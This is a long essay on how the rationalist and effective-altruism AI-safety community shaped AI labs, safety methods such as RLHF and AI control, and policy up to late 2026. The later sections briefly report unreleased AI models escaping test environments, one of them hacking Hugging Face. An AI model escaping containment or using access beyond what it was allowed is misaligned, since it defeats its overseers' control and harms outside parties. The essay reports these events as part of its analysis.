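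OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way. Other developers adopted versions of the method, some of which replace many of the human judgements with an AI's. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) call it the most institutionalised way AI safety researchers involve people, but complain that it treats those people as a training signal instead of studying how AI affects them.

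MIRI had used "alignment" to mean making a superintelligence serve humanity's interests. Ouyang and colleagues used it for a more modest goal, making a model follow its user's intentions, and they state that they aligned their model with the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not with human values in general. A chatbot that answers politely is much more useful than one that doesn't, but its politeness is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do when nobody can check its work.

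Learning from human judgements predates Christiano's team. In their paper, they list earlier work going back to 2009 and say they follow the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's group, which had published in 2012 and 2014. Their formula for comparisons comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The team's new contribution was making the approach work with large neural networks and much harder tasks. Other researchers were also using human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems before InstructGPT.

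Somebody would probably have trained chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) even without the alignment researchers. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues this about ChatGPT, which he credits to John Schulman's team at OpenAI. He thinks Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. But Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so it is hard to say what he would have done if nobody around him had been thinking about alignment.

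### Olah, Askell and Shlegeris

Chris Olah, whom Matthews met at the effective altruism conference in 2015, was already working on neural networks at Google. He later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the attempt to work out, piece by piece, what calculations a trained network performs. For example, a researcher might find a group of artificial neurons that detects curves in an image, then trace how later neurons combine curves into a wheel. Matthews says that Olah more or less founded this field. Others had been producing pictures of what individual neurons respond to for some years, but Olah started a research programme to reverse engineer networks fully, and continued it at Anthropic, which he co-founded. If the programme succeeds, it will partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint that developers build black boxes.

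In 2015 Amanda Askell was writing a doctorate in philosophy and did not yet work on AI safety full time. She later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper at OpenAI. After moving to Anthropic, she led a 2021 paper proposing that a language assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI's team used those three criteria to evaluate InstructGPT. She now leads the work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, including how it should handle disagreement, uncertainty and requests it ought to refuse.

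Buck Shlegeris, a former software engineer at PayPal, worked at MIRI and then helped to found Redwood Research, which became known for "AI control". Its researchers assume that a model may be trying to deceive its users, and design checks that should catch it if so. In one such check, a weaker but more trusted model reviews the stronger model's code and sends the most suspicious parts to a person. This is close to Vinge's old problem of the prisoner and the jailers, but Redwood's researchers can measure how often a model gets past the checks.

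Olah would probably have studied neural networks without the community, though perhaps with less concern for safety. The community seems to have influenced Askell and Shlegeris more, since neither was working on AI when they became involved.

### How much of the field is theirs?

The methods that made AI powerful have a separate history. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces neural networks back to the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the 1950s, and attributes their recent success to the growing supply of data and computing power. The computing power came largely from graphics chips developed for video games. The Google researchers who designed the transformer in 2017 were trying to improve machine translation.

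The community's influence is uneven even in safety research, where one would expect it to be greatest. Bo and colleagues trace the field's early focus on alignment to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing about existential risk. But for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that they had found by November 2023, and sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs, and the rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes corrigibility.

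That result partly reflects how they searched. They looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many ordinary engineering papers. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish first, and included only the most influential preprints. The count therefore understates the community's share, but it still shows that hundreds of researchers have worked on making AI safe without needing the community's theories. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that the number of papers had grown since 2016, the year "Concrete Problems" was published, but they attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning.

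The community's ideas are also only one of many influences on the study of whether machines could deserve rights, a field they might have been expected to dominate. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) treats transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly in moral decisions today) as one of eleven streams, alongside others such as animal ethics, law and science fiction. He searched the text of 270 publications for keywords and found Asimov's name in 71. These counts measure what authors mention, which may differ from what influenced them.

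## Did they speed up the technology they feared?

Some of those who built the community's institutions think they helped bring on the danger they had warned about. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk. In January 2023 he and his colleague Ben Pace told the tenants that it would close. They published their reasons in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). Rent, food and drink cost about $105,000 a month, but Habryka's main worry was that the work he was supporting might be doing harm. He thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world without them. He was unsure about much of this, but it felt to him as though "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning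 that the timelines would have been quite different without the community.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who has long moved in rationalist circles, made a harsher version of the charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), comparing the community to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal plants. He recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might inspire people to build AGI faster. Both knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. Outsiders have said much the same. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) calls those who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions.

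According to this argument, the warnings persuaded ambitious people that AGI was possible and enormously powerful. Some of them founded laboratories, helped by the community's money and later its recruits. Safety researchers then developed methods that made the models good enough to sell, and each new laboratory that promised to be careful gave the others another rival to beat. All of this could be true and still have made little difference if other people would soon have done the same.

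### Attention

The best evidence that warnings attracted founders is about OpenAI. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) recalls that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself and control as much of it as he could. Habryka wrote more generally in October 2022 that talk of alignment had made people "really hyped about AGI" without making them more hesitant to race towards it.

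Landau-Taylor also says that the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico inspired OpenAI more directly, but there is little evidence for that. When Altman proposed a laboratory by email, he gave Google's lead as the reason. DeepMind, which Google had bought by then, is also an imperfect example of fear speeding up the technology, because Legg already believed in AGI before Yudkowsky had become known for his warnings.

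Without any of this, large companies would still have invested in neural networks, as they had since AlexNet's success. Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google and continued much the same research. But few people in 2015 were willing to devote a company to building AGI, and without Bostrom's book Musk and Altman might not have done so. In that case Google would have faced less competition for several years and might have hurried less.

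### Money and people

The community's money was tiny compared with what came later, as its defenders often point out, but a small sum can matter a great deal when nobody else is offering money. The strongest example is DeepMind in 2010. If Thiel's firm had refused to invest, the founders might have spent another year or two looking for money, or given up and taken university jobs.

Investors were much keener to fund AI companies by the time Anthropic needed money. Inflection, an AI company Suleyman co-founded in 2022, raised $225 million that spring without effective altruists leading the round. Anthropic's founders included some of the people behind GPT-3, so they would very probably have found other backers. Those backers might have demanded votes and board seats, so the community's money may have had more effect on who controls Anthropic than on when its models appeared.

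Recruitment is harder to assess. Landau-Taylor says, without giving a count, that the community supplied a substantial fraction of the top researchers at these laboratories. He says its leaders openly encouraged this from 2015 to 2022, when they let the laboratories recruit at effective altruism conferences. Habryka also thought people worried about AGI had been responsible for much of the progress towards it. He considered the alternative that the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas and would have done well anyway, but thought this explanation somewhat less likely.

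Dario Amodei is the most important case. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by an effective altruist who writes as henryaj, quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI came to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually, but other leaders supported him. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and came to appreciate the risks afterwards.

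Other companies were building larger models too. In February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. A year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, and Nvidia and Google had built models of sizes in between. At that rate of growth, about elevenfold a year, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, roughly eight months after OpenAI did. The true gap may have been longer, because these companies were partly following OpenAI's example.

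### Methods that made the models useful

The EA Forum essay *When is AI safety research harmful* describes two ways safety research can make AI more capable. It can help people get systems to do what they want, which makes the systems more useful. It may also require giving systems new abilities, such as a good model of human psychology.

On 26 January 2023, Habryka guessed that reinforcement learning from human feedback had removed an obstacle to selling language models and caused a huge rise in investment, and that it might start an arms race between Microsoft and Google. Less than two weeks later, Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine.

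Even without Christiano's method, a popular chatbot would probably have appeared within a year or two of ChatGPT. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the public. Two of its engineers left, founded Character.AI and opened a chatbot to everyone in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Google also showed in 2021 that a model follows instructions much better after training on examples of instructions and answers, without the human comparisons Christiano's method relies on.

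The other method that henryaj blames is the scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more computing power, data and parameters. OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, published one for language models in 2020. According to henryaj, nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without such a forecast. Yet researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu had published similar patterns in 2017. OpenAI was unusual in betting so much money on them so early.

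Estimates for these steps cannot be added together. Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-3 or ChatGPT, so counting all three separately counts the same effect several times. Part of any delay might also have been made up later, because chips keep getting cheaper and latecomers can copy what others have learned. In February 2023, Altman used a related argument to defend an early start, suggesting that developers who wait accumulate unused computing power and may then advance dangerously fast. His argument looked weaker a year later, when newspapers reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the supply of chips.

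A reasonable guess is that the community brought today's language models forward by between several months and a few years, mostly through OpenAI. Henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway, but he doubts that anyone else wanted to spend millions of dollars training language models at the time. The record before 2020 gives some support to that doubt.

### Did careful laboratories make the race worse?

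Habryka thought that Anthropic's plan amounted to "we are the good guys". The company would do a lot of work on more powerful AI to have influence when AI became dangerous, and then behave better than its rivals. He did not think the plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was merely "adding another player to an AI arms race".

Events in 2022 give him some support. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT appeared, but offered it only as a private preview. Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's executives had hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic gave OpenAI a reason to rush despite holding back its own chatbot.

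Amodei's defence is the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competitors can also copy published safety methods. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well as to better safety, and that it could pursue better safety from second place. He also considers the safety standard Anthropic sets badly inadequate.

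Whether Anthropic's existence helps depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. One reader, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), supposes that things go well 80% of the time if the careful company gets there quickly, and 60% of the time if any other company does. On those numbers, he argues, it would be a mistake for the careful company to stop alone. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of arriving first. Its presence then raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If it also makes everybody hurry, and this lowers every company's chance of success by more than seven percentage points, the world would be safer without it, though nobody has measured any of these numbers.

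Some evidence suggests that people from the community made their laboratories safer. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more research on alignment than most of their competitors. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's safety index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and DeepMind a C−, while Meta and Musk's company xAI each got a D. The institute comes from the same circles and grades companies on what those circles value. Musk's poor grade also suggests that alarm about AI does not by itself make someone a careful developer.

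A leading AI company could also use its position by shutting down. The EA Forum essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* disputes the common excuse that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments would probably pay attention. No laboratory has tried this, and one that did would lose its influence over the remaining companies.

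### Would more time have helped?

Tyler Cowen, an economist, accepts much of Habryka's account but draws a happier conclusion. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he congratulates the movement on its remarkable influence and calls the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists. He also argues that AI progress and interest in funding AI safety cannot be separated, since nobody would take much interest in the safety of a technology that was not advancing. For people who expect AI to bring better medicine and faster growth, as Max More does, the community deserves credit for any years by which it made AI arrive sooner.

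Landau-Taylor has another reason to doubt that delay is good. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so if AGI were near, he would want it to arrive before they decay further. In January 2025 he saw no sign that it was near.

Readers replied that he had misunderstood why people want more time. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one wrote that most of these people want it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates even if governments get worse. On the EA Forum, a commenter on the same essay wrote that slower progress gives people longer to learn from accidents that do damage without killing everyone.

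Not everyone in the LessWrong discussion thought that more time would be enough. A member of Lightcone's staff, imagining that he had a hundred years to build up the field, gave himself "maybe a 25% chance of success". Another participant, who was more hopeful, guessed that all the money spent on AI alignment and governance over twenty years came to less than one year's budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory, so people had hardly begun to try. If he is right, losing even two years could be serious, but if the problem is close to insoluble, those two years would have done little more than delay the outcome.

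### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Anthropic's strategy assumes that a careful company will slow down when the danger requires it. By 2026 many people inside the industry doubted that any company could do this alone. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Schulman and Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up.

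On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the trained parameters). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

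Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

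The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated what these measures would achieve, and *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
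| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model, and each model would otherwise help build the next. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and the results for the longer wait are very uncertain. His group welcomed the measures but wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments negotiated an international slowdown lasting many years.

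It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Someone else replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a great sacrifice, though share prices move for many reasons. In September the critic David Karpf had complained that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests could not be aligned. The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

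OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

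OpenAI had already paused once. Altman and Brockman said that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Both companies have shown that they can pause part of their work, and Anthropic did so without being forced to by an accident. Neither has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders. A better test will come if Anthropic is still dissatisfied in January, or if a rival responds to its delay by slowing down instead of catching up.

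### Records that would narrow the dispute

The emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit help explain why OpenAI's founders wanted a laboratory, but they contain little evidence of what other companies would have done without it. Google's plans for LaMDA in 2021 and 2022 would be more useful, especially any proposed release date. Microsoft's papers on its investments in OpenAI might show whether it had considered building a comparable model itself. For DeepMind, the most important record would be a list of the investors its founders approached in 2010, with their answers.

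The laboratories could also ask their early researchers how they came to work on AGI and what other jobs they had been offered. The community's recruiting changed little if most of the people who built GPT-3 would otherwise have done similar work at Google, but Landau-Taylor's case is much stronger if many would have stayed in physics or philosophy.

Anthropic's delay should be easier to check. Its computing records would show when it first scheduled the pretraining run, and whether the chips reserved for it went to safety work or to other research on making models more capable. Anthropic has begun giving some outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and they could publish what the records show.

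## How much influence do they have on governments and the public?

Few politicians took the idea that AI could cause human extinction seriously before ChatGPT was released. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his article, people in the briefing room laughed.

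Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit with funding from Open Philanthropy, published a milder statement. Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates and several Chinese professors signed it. Some signatories came from the community or its donors, including Legg, Christiano, Tallinn and Moskovitz. But the first two names were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Yann LeCun, the third winner, did not sign and has long dismissed fears of extinction from AI.

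The one-sentence statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is, but they made it hard to claim that only LessWrong readers worried about it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the statement carefully. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

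### Fellows, think tanks and government institutes

Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy work in Washington by 2019, when it gave $55 million to start a centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny was the centre's first director, and Helen Toner was on the staff. Matheny later moved to RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, hundreds of times what GPT-3 had needed.

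*Politico* also described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which used Open Philanthropy's money to pay the salaries of technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. A senator gets an expert free of charge, and the donor helps decide what kinds of expert are available. Critics said that such fellows drew attention away from present harms, such as biased software, towards speculative ones. Horizon answered that it did not choose fellows for their views on extinction. Scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and technology companies spend heavily on lobbying, but it was unusual for one donor to pay for so much of the expertise on a new subject.

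The British and American governments both hired from the same circles when they set up institutes to test AI models. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, had worked with Christiano at OpenAI. Christiano became head of safety at the American institute in April 2024, after *VentureBeat* reported, citing unnamed sources, that some staff were threatening to resign over his ties to effective altruism. Both men were natural choices, because few other people had spent years thinking about how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

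The community's policy gains were easy to reverse. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Within months Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name. In California, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker law that mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

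### A scenario, a book and a senator

*AI 2027* reached the White House within weeks of publication. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. In the scenario, the race with China leads to disaster, but an official who already worries about China can take it as a reason to race harder. Vance's remark is good evidence that important people read the scenario, but it doesn't show that any policy changed as a result.

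Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ben Bernanke recommended it. He later became a trustee of Anthropic, a company Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. The *New York Times* reviewer found the book insufferable. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker argued that prophets of doom help AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful. Some effective altruists, including William MacAskill, also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were far too certain.

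In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, along with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In March 2026 Yudkowsky, once a regular on a libertarian mailing list, appeared with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. Sanders had his own reasons to distrust the industry, and had already called for a halt to new data centres, mainly on behalf of workers and people paying electricity bills.

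The campaign also paid for some of its publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety, through a programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month. Labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a joint declaration with safety groups, though these allies did not necessarily share the movement's worst fears.

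### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. He explained why he left in seven posts on X, from an account with fewer than a hundred followers. In the first, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*).

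His most quoted claim was that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but had convinced itself that nobody else would act responsibly and that it therefore had to get there first. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

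Coxon had no secret to reveal, and he rejects the word "whistleblower". In a *Time* interview that The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reprints, he said he left because AI was speeding up and was not under control. In July OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported similar incidents, and in late August METR found that OpenAI's was worse than first understood. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so. According to To Vima, which reprinted the *Wall Street Journal*'s first story, he feared that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

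Coxon's former colleagues agreed with his thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who by some accounts had left the company in August, called Coxon's description "broadly accurate".

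Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation the next day. He wrote that without better alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die. On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei's essay of the day before proposed slowing progress, not stopping the training of models, so Coxon and his former employer still differed over what to do.

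### Members of Congress respond

PBS News Hour opened with the story the following evening. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do, although he had mentioned a ban. Audience figures vary between news reports because the count kept rising.

| Post | When counted | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | September 2026 | 6.1 million |
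| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | After 48 hours | About 1 million |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | 9 September, PBS News Hour | Over 70 million |
| | 9 September, Axios | Over 115 million |
| | 10 September, Forlini | Over 150 million |
| | 13 September, paddo | 169 million |

Some reports mistakenly treated the number of views as the number of people. X can count the same user more than once, and it counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, although most of those users probably scrolled past.

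But politicians did notice. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders wrote that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and invited senators to a briefing. The *Wall Street Journal* had described the bill, written with the Texas congressman Greg Casar, as already introduced the week before. SiliconANGLE quotes Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with her own bill to regulate advanced models, as saying it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long critical essay on the rationalists, counts more than two dozen members of Congress who said something had to be done. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty.

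Several of these politicians had been working on the subject before Coxon resigned. Rep. Casar's office had already complained in a letter that Anthropic would not give members of Congress the information they wanted about its three escape incidents. Coxon did not write these members' bills, but he gave them a larger audience.

Timing explains much of the difference between Coxon's reception and Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity bills. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others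 hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are no reason to believe Coxon over Sharma, or to believe either of them.

### Who was behind it?

*Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile, recounts that Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. After Cambridge he joined London's rationalists and lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and venue for people interested in technology and politics. He says he identifies with rationalist thinking but not with some of the associated habits, such as veganism. Daniel Kokotajlo encouraged him to resign as they walked around the Berkeley campus, shortly before he did so. Kokotajlo also helped spread the thread within minutes.

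Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, uses this background to argue that Coxon was a committed believer who entered the laboratories and later chose when to speak, rather than a programmer who became frightened of his own work. He cites a claim that Moskovitz's foundation gave Coxon a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022, though he admits that the exact figure is now online gossip. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published its interview 18 minutes before the thread. On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, alleged that a public relations firm with AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with outside organisations. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted the allegation on a conservative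 forum.

The early interview shows that Coxon planned his publicity, as most people who resign in public do. If the story about the firm is true, he misled people about the help he had, which would be a fair reason to trust him less. Goertzel is right that Coxon's fears were old, but they look sincere. Coxon also spent three years making models more capable, which someone trying to sabotage the race would be unlikely to do. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and he kept his stake in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments took his advice.

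### The backlash

Opponents had been calling the movement a lobby long before this. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI's critics to the sincere "Baptists" who campaigned for Prohibition and whose success made money for bootleggers. The bootleggers, in his comparison, are AI companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. That October he argued in a manifesto that slowing AI down is a form of murder, because AI could save lives. He was close to the effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible and chose its name to mock effective altruism.

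In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. After Coxon resigned, Sacks said that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated the claims. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy-op". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He trusted the free market and cooperation with government to limit the harm. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called talk of armageddon irresponsible. Trump said that a capable president was a sufficient guardrail. China accused the Americans of fearmongering.

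The industry has a lobby too. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law on AI safety. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, quotes OpenAI employees who insist that the fund does not speak for the company. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Critics are right that the warnings about AI have financial backing, but a great deal of money also goes to efforts to dismiss them.

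A more serious accusation is that talk of extinction may provoke violence. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes online posts by a man suspected of attacking Altman. In one, the suspect wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI, a protest group whose online community he had used, said he had no formal role in the group and condemned the attack. Altman wrote that people's fear of AI was justified but that violence was not. A warning that a few companies may kill everyone could be true even if it provokes violence, but anyone who gives that warning to the public should expect some listener to conclude that violence is justified, and has a duty to argue against that conclusion.

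### Should a warning be judged by its source?

Josh Marshall founded the political site Talking Points Memo, which published his article *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* on 17 September. In it, he called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, which he abbreviated to ERL, a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas. He was unsure what to make of the predictions of disaster because so many of the people making them believed these ideas. But he warned readers that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

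Marshall is right. Coxon made two separate claims, that people inside the laboratories fear extinction and that their fear is justified. Hubinger and Marks confirmed the first about themselves and their colleagues, so Coxon's youth in rationalist London hardly matters there. It does matter for the second, because most readers cannot check the argument and must decide how much weight to give the person making it.

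Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If people like Coxon would warn of one whether or not the danger was real, his warning is no evidence of danger, and the reader's estimate should stay at 5%. If they are twice as likely to give the warning when the danger is real, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%. A second warning should raise it much less than the first if it comes from someone who read the same books and has the same friends, and more if it comes from someone who reached the same view in a different way.

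The same test applies to the people who dismissed the warning. Huang sells the chips, Musk owns a rival company, and Michael's department was fighting Anthropic in court. Readers who discount Coxon because of his friends should also discount these men because of their interests, and then look at evidence that does not depend on anyone's character, starting with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Duncan, who distrusts the rationalists far more than Marshall does, reaches a similar practical conclusion. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay, summarises his remedy as compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results, and outside supervision.

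### Would people worry without them?

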